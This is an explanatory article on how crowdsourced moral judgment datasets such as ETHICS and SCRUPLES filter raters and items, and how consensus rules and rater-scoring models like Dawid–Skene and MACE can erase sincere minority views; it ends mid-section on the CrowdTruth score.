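# Annotator Quality Filtering in Crowdsourced Moral Judgment Datasets

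## Moral judgment datasets and what counts as a wrong answer

A moral judgment dataset pairs short texts describing actions or situations with people's verdicts on whether each action is right or wrong. Researchers use such datasets to train language models that give moral verdicts, and to test how closely a model's verdicts match those of people. The people who supply the verdicts are called raters here (many papers say annotators, labelers or workers). They mostly work online for small payments, and some click through the task without reading it. Dataset makers respond with annotator quality filtering, a general name for dropping some raters, giving others less weight, or discarding the texts on which raters disagree.

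Filtering raises few questions of principle in a dataset of animal photographs, because a rater who keeps labeling cats as dogs is not paying attention. Moral questions have no comparable answer key. If one rater calls a lie acceptable and nine call it wrong, the one may have misread the text or may have thought harder about lying than the others, and the recorded label would be the same in either case.

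### From scenario to trained model

A dataset starts with its items, the scenarios or actions that raters will judge. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares human and model judgments, describes the usual procedure, in which one group of participants writes stories from open-ended instructions and another group labels them. This produces many items quickly, but the writing is often careless, and nobody controls which morally relevant details change from one story to the next. Nie and colleagues instead took 62 moral stories from four cognitive science papers, where researchers had varied a few factors on purpose, such as whether the harm was avoidable. Other datasets use posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask who was at fault. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026)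 uses 135 dilemmas from that forum and deliberately over-represents the controversial ones. The source of the items largely determines how much disagreement there is to filter, since, as Nie and colleagues note, people generally agree about crowd-written scenarios.

The makers then recruit raters, often through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They may screen people with a qualification test, or remove those who fail attention checks (questions with an answer fixed in advance) during the task. The raters for *MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset of actions set in images, came only from the United States and Britain. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) examined the data behind Delphi, a 2021 model that answers free-form moral questions, and found that where the source datasets included demographic information, the raters were overwhelmingly white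 and based in the United States.

Next, several raters label each item. Suppose an item describes a woman who suspects her partner of an affair and reads his messages while he sleeps. Seven of ten raters answer "wrong" and three answer "not wrong". Ten labels per item is more than is usual in this field. Three raters checked each of Delphi's answers, though Nie and colleagues collected 25 answers per story. If 70 percent of a population thinks the woman acted wrongly, three raters picked at random will be unanimous 37 percent of the time, which hides the disagreement, and about 22 percent of the time the majority of the three will answer "not wrong".

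After any filtering, dataset makers usually store the most common answer, the majority label, as the item's only answer. Nie and colleagues, however, added a third category, "ambiguous", for stories on which between 40 and 60 percent of people said yes, and 29 of their 62 moral stories fell into it. A majority label would have recorded each of these near-ties as a yes or a no. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and several thought their items were genuinely ambiguous but needed one label per item for later use.

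The last step is to train a model on the recorded judgments. Talat and colleagues write the dataset as N pairs (sₙ, jₙ), each a situation and a recorded judgment, and presume that training adjusts the model to maximize the sum of log p(jₙ | sₙ), where p(j | s) is the probability the model gives to judgment j in situation s. Training therefore favors whatever judgments the dataset records. For the message-reading item, the best-fitting model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 if all ten labels stay in the data, but a probability of 1 if only the majority label stays. Delphi's makers used this kind of training on a large scale. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), they further trained an existing language model on 1.7 million judgments compiled from five crowdsourced datasets, including ETHICS, a collection of clear-cut scenarios.

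### Removing a rater, weighting a rater, discarding an item

Papers use "quality control" for three acts with quite different effects. One is removing a rater, which deletes every label that person gave. Suppose the dataset's makers remove two of the three people who answered "not wrong" about the messages, because those two often disagree with other raters. The count becomes seven "wrong" to one "not wrong", and agreement on the item rises from 70 to 87.5 percent.

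Weighting keeps a rater's labels but reduces their influence, typically using a competence score, a statistical estimate of how often the rater's answer matches the model's estimate of the correct answer. If seven raters answer "wrong" and the three dissenters each count for half, the tally is 7 to 1.5, or 82 percent for "wrong".

Discarding an item deletes every label it received and removes the scenario from the model's training data. A rule that requires 75 percent agreement would discard the message-reading item, which originally had 70 percent. If the two dissenters are removed first, the same rule keeps the item as a clear case of wrongdoing. The order in which annotators and items are filtered can therefore determine whether a contested item is dropped or treated as settled.

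Recent papers use item rules of this type. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) takes an existing set of dilemmas and keeps only those where three raters agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks a stated moral rule. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) requires, among other things, that two thirds of raters pick the intended option and that fewer than half flag the item as unclear; 80 of its 89 moral pairs passed. The flag is useful because raters can report a badly written item directly, so researchers don't have to infer the fault from disagreement.

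### Four standards of error

All three acts presuppose that some labels are worse than others. A label can be judged by at least four standards: the written instructions, what most people think, the rater's own sincere view, and moral truth.

Suppose the instructions for the message-reading item are to mark an action wrong if it invades someone's privacy without consent. Ana, whose former husband hid an affair for years, reads the item carefully and answers "not wrong". Ben clicks "wrong" without reading the item, because that button comes first.

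| Standard | Ana's "not wrong" | Ben's "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Error | Correct |
| What most people think | Error | Correct |
| The rater's own sincere view | Correct | Error, since he formed no view |
| Moral truth | Open | Open |

Ben passes the two tests that a dataset maker can run cheaply, and Ana fails both.

"What most people think" is meaningful only for a specified population. Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025), in *HISTOIRESMORALES*, translated 12,000 English moral stories into French and asked four French raters whether a sample of 500 still fitted French norms. About 98 percent of the stated norms did, which suggests that these two cultures share much of their everyday morality. However, the test was lenient, because a norm counted as shared even if one of the four raters rejected it. It is also unclear whether matching the majority is an achievement.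 Nie and colleagues report "agreement" between models and people rather than "accuracy" because they do not want to imply that more of it is better.

A rater's sincere view is hard to determine, but researchers can check a label by asking the rater about it again. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), where the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, raters explained their labels and later judged whether those explanations held up. A label counts as an error when none of the raters who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. *Consistency is Key* (2023) similarly proposes comparing raters' answers with their own earlier answers as well as with each other's. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported how consistent raters were with themselves.

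The phrase "ground truth" seems to imply that labels can be checked against moral truth. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out that this presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims report facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers dispute this view. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express something closer to an attitude and are neither true nor false, so neither Ana nor the majority can be mistaken about a moral fact. Error theorists hold that moral claims do aim to state facts but are all false because there are no objective values, so the seven "wrong" labels would be false too. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that even if realism is correct, a crowd's answers record only how a certain group of people responded, which is a sociological fact.

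*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) concedes that if there are no moral facts, social acceptability is the best available target and crowd data are the right tool for measuring it. Its narrower objection is that researchers often believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. A moral realist could instead argue that agreement among many careful people is evidence of moral truth, even though it does not constitute it. That argument is respectable, but it requires raters who judge independently and tend to be right, and a filter that removes dissenters itself produces the agreement that was supposed to be the evidence. Talat and colleagues add that ethical norms develop through debate and dissent from accepted views, so an average of present opinion leaves out the process by which opinion improves.

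### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

Dataset makers can decide what they are asking raters for without settling metaethics. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own opinion. The resulting dataset works like a detailed survey and suits someone who wants to model a range of beliefs. Under prescriptive instructions, raters set their opinion aside and apply a rule the dataset makers have written. This suits, for example, a social media company that needs its content policy applied consistently.

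To compare descriptive and prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition. Pairs of raters agreed on average 73.9 percent of the time in the descriptive group, 93.7 percent in the prescriptive group and 72.5 percent in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15, respectively.

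The posts were about hate, not moral dilemmas, and all of them had already split an earlier set of raters two to one, so the exact figures will not carry over to moral datasets. The short definition given to the control group had almost no effect, and those raters seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. A moral dataset built with a two-line instruction therefore probably records its raters' opinions, even if its makers intended something else.

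Looking for a rater at fault makes sense under prescriptive instructions, because disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. Under descriptive instructions, Röttger and colleagues argue, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters are doing. Yet dataset makers often ask raters what they personally think and then grade them against the majority as though there had been a rule. Talat and colleagues find a similar shift from description to prescription in Delphi, whose makers called it a model of descriptive ethics although it gives moral verdicts on whatever users type in.

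Written rules do not remove judgment either. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, including a dress code and a school meal policy. They asked some people whether an item had the features that the code prohibits and asked others whether it broke the code. They call the factual questions "descriptive", but Röttger uses that word differently. With 20 raters per item in each condition, people were consistently less likely to report a violation than to report the prohibited features, even though the code makes any item with those features a violation. The average gap per item ranged from about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments to 20 for meals and pets. A rater could likewise agree that the woman opened private messages without consent and still hesitate to say that she broke the privacy rule.

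### Why a label differs

Most labels that differ from the rest have one of four causes. Carelessness is answering without reading or judging the item. Misreading is trying but misunderstanding the text or the instructions, perhaps from fatigue. An ambiguous item leaves out something the judgment depends on, such as whether the couple in the example had agreed to share their phones. A minority view is a considered judgment, based on a correct reading, that most raters of the item do not share.

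The last two are easy to confuse. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates them with examples from hate speech. A threat to "take out" someone described by a slur may refer to a person or a dog, and more context would settle which. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people still disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Adding context to the message-reading item might lead some of the ten raters to agree, but it would not change the judgment of a rater who thinks that suspicion of betrayal justifies looking.

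Counts of how often each cause leads to disagreement are hard to find for moral scenarios, and the nearest evidence comes from offensive language. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues had a linguist assign a main cause to the disagreement on each of 2,574 tweets. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information, and 12 to sloppy work. The raters had already passed strict quality control, so the last figure is weak evidence about an unscreened crowd. The linguist also inferred the causes from the tweets without asking the raters, and a second linguist's choices matched only moderately well. In *ToxiREX* (2026), raters reviewed their own disagreements over toxic comments. Many turned out to be slips or answers that could both be right, and most of the rest were subjective.

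A label that results from carelessness or misreading might well have been different had the same person read the item properly, so deleting it loses no information about anyone's morals. An annotator who holds a minority view would give the same label after a second reading, and deleting that label changes whose opinions the dataset describes. Because a person's views are connected, the loss is concentrated in particular topics. Removing Ana, for example, would shift the data on every item about privacy between partners.

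Filters based on agreement are especially prone to mistaking disagreement for error. Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no items will match the majority about half the time. In a dataset of contested dilemmas, a careful rater could disagree with the majority on 60 of 100 items and rank below the random clicker. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining or filtering raters who fail to follow instructions, but clarifying the instructions or improving the answer options when the label depends on personal values. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and co-authors in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters.

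Keeping every label also makes random answers hard to tell from real disagreement. If one rater in ten clicks at random between two options, an item on which all the attentive raters agree will show about 5 percent dissent. A real minority of that size would produce the same tally.

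## Discarding scenarios on which raters disagree

A consensus filter discards items on which too few raters agree. It removes questions from the dataset without judging or removing any individual rater. Careless clicking and sincere dissent can produce the same vote counts, and dropping the items that attract them is the quickest way to get rid of both.

The best-known example is ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They describe it as large enough to measure a model's grasp of ethics but too small to teach it ethics, though Delphi's makers later used the benchmark as training data.

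### How ETHICS selected its items

Workers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers then relabeled them. The longer stories came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Each part of the dataset had its own rule for which scenarios to keep.

| Part of ETHICS | What people judged | Agreement needed to keep the item |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 4 of 5 raters |
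| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 raters |
| Commonsense morality, short | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 4 of 5 raters |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits the person described | 3 of 3 raters |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | A majority of 7 raters |
| Commonsense morality, long | Whether the Reddit poster was in the wrong | 95 percent of at least 100 votes |

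Selection began before relabeling. For the short commonsense items, the instructions asked writers for one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Hendrycks and colleagues also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed Reddit stories that were highly political or sexual. They therefore applied the consensus filter to material that was already less contested than everyday moral life.

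The thresholds in the table differ more than they appear to. Requiring a majority of seven raters is a weak test, because seven people choosing between two rankings always produce a majority. The rule excludes a comparison only when that majority disagrees with the writer. If 60 percent of people share the writer's ranking, a single comparison passes about 71 percent of the time.

The Reddit rule would be far stricter than the four-of-five rule if votes were independent. A story that splits readers 90 to 10 would then get at least 95 of 100 votes for one verdict only about 6 percent of the time, but would pass the four-of-five rule about 92 percent of the time. The Reddit votes were not independent, however, because Hendrycks and colleagues took each comment that gave a clear verdict and added its upvotes to the count for that verdict. One popular comment could supply most of a story's votes,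 and the people upvoting it had just read someone else's opinion. A 95 percent share of upvotes may therefore reflect less agreement than 95 of 100 people independently giving the same verdict.

Some questions also asked raters about other people's views instead of their own. Raters ranked pleasantness from the perspective of a typical person from the United States, and a claim about desert counted as "reasonable" if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it. A rater can be plainly mistaken about what other people think, so disagreement on these items is better evidence of error than disagreement about whether an action is wrong.

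### What a four-of-five rule lets through

The effect of the rule on a contested item is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of the population that would answer "wrong", and suppose five raters come from that population at random. Reading the rule as agreement among the raters, the item survives if at least four of them give the same answer, whichever answer it is:

survival = [p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)] + [(1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p]

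The first bracket is the probability that the item is kept with the label "wrong", and the second is the probability that it is kept with the label "not wrong". For the message-reading item, where p is 0.7, these are 0.528 and 0.031. The item is therefore kept about 56 percent of the time, and in about 5.5 percent of those cases (0.031 / 0.559) its label is the minority's answer.

| Split in the population | Survives 3 of 3 | Survives 4 of 5 | Survives 8 of 10 | Share of 4-of-5 survivors that store the minority's answer |
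|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 37.5% | 11% | No minority |
| 60/40 | 28% | 42% | 18% | 21% |
| 70/30 | 37% | 56% | 38% | 5.5% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 74% | 68% | 0.9% |
| 90/10 | 73% | 92% | 93% | 0.05% |

A rule that keeps only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agree still keeps more than a third of those that split people evenly, and for these either label is equally likely. Suppose writers produce 1,000 scenarios, of which 600 split people 95 to 5, 200 split them 70 to 30, and 200 split them evenly. The rule keeps about 586 of the first group, 112 of the second and 75 of the third. Contested scenarios, meaning those in the second and third groups, fall from 40 percent of the dataset to 24 percent. The 187 that remain each get a single label, which doesn't show that people disagree about them.

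The number of raters matters as much as the threshold. Requiring eight of ten raters to agree sets the same 80 percent threshold as requiring four of five, but it keeps less than a third as many evenly split items and loses no more of the clear ones. Requiring three of three discards more 70/30 items than requiring four of five, but about 7 percent of the 70/30 items it keeps carry the minority's answer, compared with 5.5 percent under four of five, because three matching answers are easier to get by chance.

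The rule could also mean that four of the five raters had to agree with the label the scenario's writer intended, which would be a stricter filter. An evenly split item would survive 19 percent of the time. If writers were divided in the same proportions as everyone else, a 70/30 item would survive 38 percent of the time, and about 2.4 percent of the survivors would be labeled with the minority's answer. Some disputed items remain under either reading. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), new raters judged 500 selected ETHICS items, and pairs of raters agreed 88 percent of the time.

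The surviving disputes are probably not spread evenly over the dataset. ETHICS has two test sets. To build the harder one, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small models and picked the items on which they did worst. This technique, called adversarial filtration, removes items that a model can solve from superficial cues. But a model trained on the other items would also tend to get an item wrong if it was labeled with the minority's answer, so the procedure may well have gathered such items into the hard set. The normal test set went through an additional round of consensus cleaning.

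### The comparison with raters in India

All the original raters were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how much culture affected the labels by asking English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers in India to relabel the commonsense test set. Ten workers judged each short item, and their majority answer, with ties broken at random, matched the existing label 93.9 percent of the time.

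The 94 percent agreement between the two cultures covers only scenarios that had already been filtered, so it does not measure their agreement on moral questions in general. The writers had avoided divisive topics, and the scenarios had passed the four-of-five rule and the additional cleaning of the test set. In the invented batch of 1,000 scenarios, a second pass with the same rule would reduce contested items from 24 percent to about 14 percent. The comparison did not include the Reddit stories, which involve longer and messier conflicts.

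Taking a majority of ten also hides much individual dissent. If every Indian rater had a 26 percent chance of rejecting the stored label on each item, the majority would still match it about 94 percent of the time. The real dissent was surely less uniform, so its true rate could be much lower, but the published figure isn't enough to determine it.

The comparison is still useful because the filter removes items that divide North American and British raters, but cannot remove an item on which they all agree and Indian raters do not. The 93.9 percent agreement is therefore some evidence that such items are uncommon among simple everyday scenarios. The remaining 6.1 percent is hard to interpret. In the main text, Hendrycks and colleagues take it to suggest some disagreement across cultures, but in the appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and other misunderstandings.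 Asking the Indian raters to explain their answers would have helped separate the two. The paper also reports the 93.9 percent as the Indian raters' "accuracy", which makes the American label correct by definition.

### Keeping the whole tally

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) drew *SCRUPLES* from the same Reddit forum but kept stories on which people disagreed. The dataset has 32,766 stories, each with the number of people who gave each verdict, and 626,714 verdicts in total. A commenter could blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Lourie and colleagues filtered out posts for reasons such as being deleted or very short, but did not require any level of agreement. They argue that a model should learn to predict both when people will disagree and what they will say when they agree.

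They also counted each direct reply to the story as one verdict, however many upvotes it had. This makes the verdicts more independent of one another than the votes in ETHICS, though commenters could still read earlier replies before writing their own.

When a dataset keeps the tally of verdicts on a story that divides people, no model can score perfectly, because none can guess every individual's verdict. This is true even of an ideal predictor that knows the exact share of the community behind each verdict. Lourie and colleagues estimate how well this ideal predictor would do. They assume that each story has its own true shares, use all the tallies to infer how such shares tend to be distributed, and average the ideal predictor's score over the shares that could plausibly have produced each tally. They measure performance by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when a model gives low probability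 to verdicts people actually gave. Giving all five verdicts equal probability scores 1.609, their best model scored 1.030, and the ideal predictor's estimated score was 0.742. By this estimate, disagreement among people accounts for about 72 percent of the best model's penalty, and a better model could remove at most the remaining 0.29.

Vote tallies can help a model distinguish two cases that an ordinary classifier treats as the same. A prediction of 50 percent "wrong" can mean that raters are likely to split evenly, or that they are likely to agree but either verdict is equally probable. Lourie and colleagues had their models output a distribution over possible splits (a Dirichlet distribution) instead of a single probability. With two verdicts, parameters of 50 and 50 would put most of the probability near an even split, while 1 and 1 would make every split equally likely, though both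 distributions average 50 percent. A dataset that stores only majority labels lacks the tallies a model needs to learn this difference.

The approach has drawbacks. Half of the stories have eight verdicts or fewer, and if opinion on a story is split 70/30, the share observed in eight verdicts is typically off by about 16 percentage points. The commenters are also self-selected. In one story the author shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven commenters sided with the author. But the author had posted the story because a friend thought this was rude, so at least one person who knew the facts disagreed with the commenters.

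More verdicts per story improve precision but don't correct for self-selection. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* has 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas, about 400 each, which brings the typical error on a dilemma with a 70/30 split down to around 2 percentage points.

Lourie and colleagues still filtered raters for a companion set of 10,000 pairs of actions, in which paid raters chose the less ethical action in each pair. They vetted the raters beforehand with a statistical model that scores people by their agreement with one another.

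### Separate sets for clear and ambiguous items

A compromise is to keep contested items but separate them from clear ones. Hendrycks and colleagues did this on a small scale. Alongside the main dataset, they released about 1,000 unlabeled Reddit stories on which the vote was between 40 and 60 percent, to test whether models can tell controversial stories from clear ones. They measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen controversial story than about a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Three models trained on ETHICS scored 56, 58 and 69 percent. These are 2020 models, and their low scores are not very surprising, since their training labels never included a divided verdict.

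Neither set includes stories with between 60 and 95 percent agreement. The message-reading item, at 70 percent, would have been left out of both if it had come from Reddit. Many ordinary moral disagreements presumably also have a clear majority and a substantial minority.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 language models using two sets of scenarios of similar size. For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 generated 1,142 scenarios, each with one good and one bad action. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent texts, then three raters judged whether the first action was clearly preferable. A majority vote left 687 scenarios. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had another model produce 2,000 more in the same style, and cut these down to 680 themselves.

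Raters never answered the question about a clear preference for the high-ambiguity set, so only the researchers' judgment marks its items as ambiguous. Some look fairly easy, such as one in which a friend offers to write your final paper for money and you can either decline or pay. The survey's most interesting result is that GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had firm and largely shared preferences on the ambiguous items, while most models were uncertain. All four, for instance, refused to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Without a record of how people answer, it is impossible to tell whether these models were favoring one side of a real dispute or giving the answer that nearly everyone gives.

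A consensus filter can also test for agreement on something other than which action is right. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* took its dilemmas from this high-ambiguity set, and its filter required only agreement that exactly one action breaks a rule. People can agree that lying breaks a rule against deceit and still disagree about whether to lie, so the filter can keep dilemmas whose right answer is disputed, but it excludes those in which both actions break the rule.

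*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* requires at least two-thirds of raters to agree, which with five raters means four of five, the same threshold as ETHICS. Raters had to agree both on which option is better and on whether the difference between the options, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, is a matter of morality or of something else, such as manners or self-interest. Of 242 pairs, 227 passed. The other 15 all failed because raters disagreed about what kind of standard was at stake, not about which option was better. Excluding them is sensible for a study that compares moral judgments with other kinds, but a general moral dataset with the same rule would lose cases on the border between rudeness and wrongdoing, which reflect real disagreement about how far morality extends.

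### What clear cases can measure

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason to want agreement, because they set out to test whether a model knows basic things about morality, and such a test needs questions with defensible answers. If the population splits evenly on a question, scoring a model on it only rewards guessing which answer the dataset's makers recorded. Disagreement also often comes from badly written scenarios, and a consensus filter removes many of these without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

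In 2020, clear cases were also hard enough for models to be informative. The best model averaged 71 percent on the normal test set and 48 percent on the hard one. A separate error analysis showed a failure that is obvious without a theory of moral disagreement. A smaller model gave a 97 percent probability that turning human bodies into atoms for paperclips is clearly wrong. That probability fell to 59 percent when the narrator explained that someone had asked for as many paperclips as possible.

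A high score on ETHICS is misleading when people take it as evidence about moral judgment in general. The dataset has no items designed to ask about mercy killing, so two models with the same score could give opposite advice about it. The score also doesn't show whether a model can identify which questions are contested. A model that always gives the majority's verdict with complete confidence would get full marks on a set of correctly labeled clear cases, as would a model that can also predict how many people dissent.

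Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this second ability in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 rewritten dilemmas from the same forum. For each dilemma, they collected as many verdicts from each model as there were from people, then compared the shares that were "acceptable". On dilemmas where at least 90 percent of people agreed, the models came close to the human shares. Where people were almost evenly divided, GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, and even the best-performing models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a model that never varies its answer is off by only 5 points when people split 95 to 5 but by 50 when they split evenly. A benchmark made up of 95-to-5 items would therefore have barely shown the problem.

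## Scoring raters by their agreement with others

An agreement filter removes or down-weights raters whose labels differ too often from other people's, whereas a consensus filter discards items and keeps all the raters. Applying an agreement filter requires a score for each rater. Dataset makers can compute all five scores described here from the labels alone, which makes them attractive for moral data, where no answer key exists.

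An invented example makes the scores easier to compare. Eleven raters label the same 100 items "wrong" or "not wrong". Seven hold view A and three hold view B, and all ten read every item and answer honestly. The eleventh clicks "wrong" every time without reading. Ana, who excused the woman reading her partner's messages, would be a B rater, and Ben would be the clicker. The A and B raters agree on 50 items, calling 30 "wrong" and 20 "not wrong". On the other 50, which might all concern privacy between partners, A raters answer "wrong" and B raters answer "not wrong".

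The majority label is therefore "wrong" on 80 items and "not wrong" on 20. On the divided items, the A raters and the clicker outvote the B raters eight to three.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of a rater's labels that match the majority label:

agreement = (items on which the rater gave the majority label) / (items the rater labeled)

A raters score 100 percent, B raters 50 percent and the clicker 80 percent. A filter with a 75 percent cut-off removes every B rater and keeps the clicker. The average agreement between pairs of raters then rises from 75 to 95 percent, so the dataset looks better by a common measure of quality even though its only careless rater remains. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) warns about this. Dropping the rater who agrees least always raises agreement, whatever the quality of that person's work, and the process has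 no natural stopping point until one rater is left.

A B rater's score also depends on which items are in the dataset. If only 20 of the 100 items were divided, B raters would score 80 percent and pass. Raters with the same opinions can therefore pass the filter on a set of everyday scenarios and fail it on a set of dilemmas.

The clicker does well because "wrong" is the majority label on most items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing two raters' agreement with what chance would produce:

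κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own rate of "wrong" answers but assigned them to items at random. An A rater answers "wrong" 80 percent of the time and a B rater 30 percent, so their expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. They agree on half the items, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.19. The clicker agrees with each A rater on 80 percent of items, but their expected chance agreement is also 80 percent, so kappa is 0.

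Averaging each rater's kappa with the ten others gives about 0.66 for A raters, 0.34 for B raters and 0 for the clicker. Much of the B raters' 0.34 comes from their perfect agreement with one another. A single B rater in a pool with nine A raters and the clicker would get only 0.17, so the smaller a minority is, the lower its members score.

### Inferring the answers and the error rates together

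Raw agreement relies on a majority vote in which everyone counts equally. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues object in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that raters differ in expertise, and they argue that a statistical model can estimate the differences. The oldest such model comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to know how often different observers make mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true entry.

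The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one true answer and gives each rater an error table. For every possible true answer k, the table holds the probability that the rater gives each label. Neither the answers nor the tables are known at the start, so the method alternates between two steps, written out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). The first step estimates the answers from the current tables:

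P(true answer is k) ∝ πₖ × the product, over all raters, of P(the rater's label | k)

where πₖ is the estimated share of items whose true answer is k. The second step re-estimates each table from the current answers:

P(rater gives label l | k) = (sum of P(true answer is k) over items the rater labeled l) / (sum of P(true answer is k) over all the rater's items)

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose both answers start out equally likely and every rater is assumed to be 80 percent accurate. Each label then multiplies the odds of its answer by 4. A divided item has eight "wrong" labels and three "not wrong", a surplus of five, so the odds that the true answer is "wrong" are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The answer thus becomes almost certain after one step, even though three of ten sincere people dissent. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*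 (2019) makes the general point that such a probability measures confidence in a single hidden answer and does not estimate how many people would give that answer.

In the example, the best-fitting answers are the majority labels, and the error tables come out as follows.

| Inferred true answer | A rater says "wrong" | B rater says "wrong" | Clicker says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (80 items) | 100% | 37.5% | 100% |
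| Not wrong (20 items) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the table, B raters look lenient because they never condemn an innocent act but let 62.5 percent of wrongs pass. These two rates are more informative than a single score, and someone who saw them might suspect a difference of opinion. Dataset makers who want one number can use balanced accuracy, the average of a rater's accuracy over the two rows. It is 100 percent for A raters, 69 percent for B raters and 50 percent for the clicker.

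MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler relative of this model. Paun and colleagues call it possibly the most widely applied model of its kind for language data. Hovy and colleagues assume that on each item a rater either copies the true answer or "spams", meaning that the rater picks a label without regard to the item:

P(rater gives label a | true answer t) = θ·[a = t] + (1 − θ)·ξ(a)

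The bracket is 1 if the label equals the true answer and 0 otherwise. The competence score θ is the probability that the rater is not spamming, and ξ(a) is how often the rater picks label a when spamming. Hovy and colleagues concede that real workers sometimes get the answer wrong even when they try, but they accept the simplification because a model with fewer parameters is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

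With two possible answers and the majority labels taken as true, θ equals the accuracy on the "wrong" items plus the accuracy on the "not wrong" items, minus 1. That gives 1 for A raters, 0.375 + 1 − 1 = 0.375 for B raters, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the clicker. The fitted ξ for a B rater puts all its weight on "not wrong". Although the three B raters read and judged all 100 items, the best-fitting MACE model therefore treats them as having ignored 62.5 percent of the items and clicked "not wrong" on each of those.

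A rater with view A who read 37.5 percent of the items and clicked "not wrong" on the rest would have, on average, exactly the same error table as a B rater. The two would get the same score, so no cut-off on θ can keep one and remove the other.

MACE works well on tasks with an answer key. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks with expert answers: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which of two events came first, and which sense of a word a text uses. They correlated each method's rater scores with the share of items each rater got right. The best version of MACE had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement. Average kappa reached 0.80 on the event task but only 0.13 on word senses, where nearly everyone chose the same few labels and kappa overestimated how much of the agreement was due to chance.

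Hovy and colleagues use θ to weight raters, and they present not having to discard anyone as an advantage. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which tests several of these scores as spam detectors, notes that some later dataset makers instead exclude everyone below a chosen competence threshold.

### The CrowdTruth worker score

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, designed their score to avoid blaming raters for ambiguous items. They compute the quality of raters and items together, so that disagreement on an unclear item costs a rater less than disagreement on a clear one. A rater's score is a product of two averages:

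WQS(i) = WWA(i) × WUA(i)

WWA(i) = Σ s(i, j, u)·WQS(j)·UQS(u) / Σ WQS(j)·UQS(u)

WUA(i) = Σ c(i, u)·UQS(u) / Σ UQS(u)

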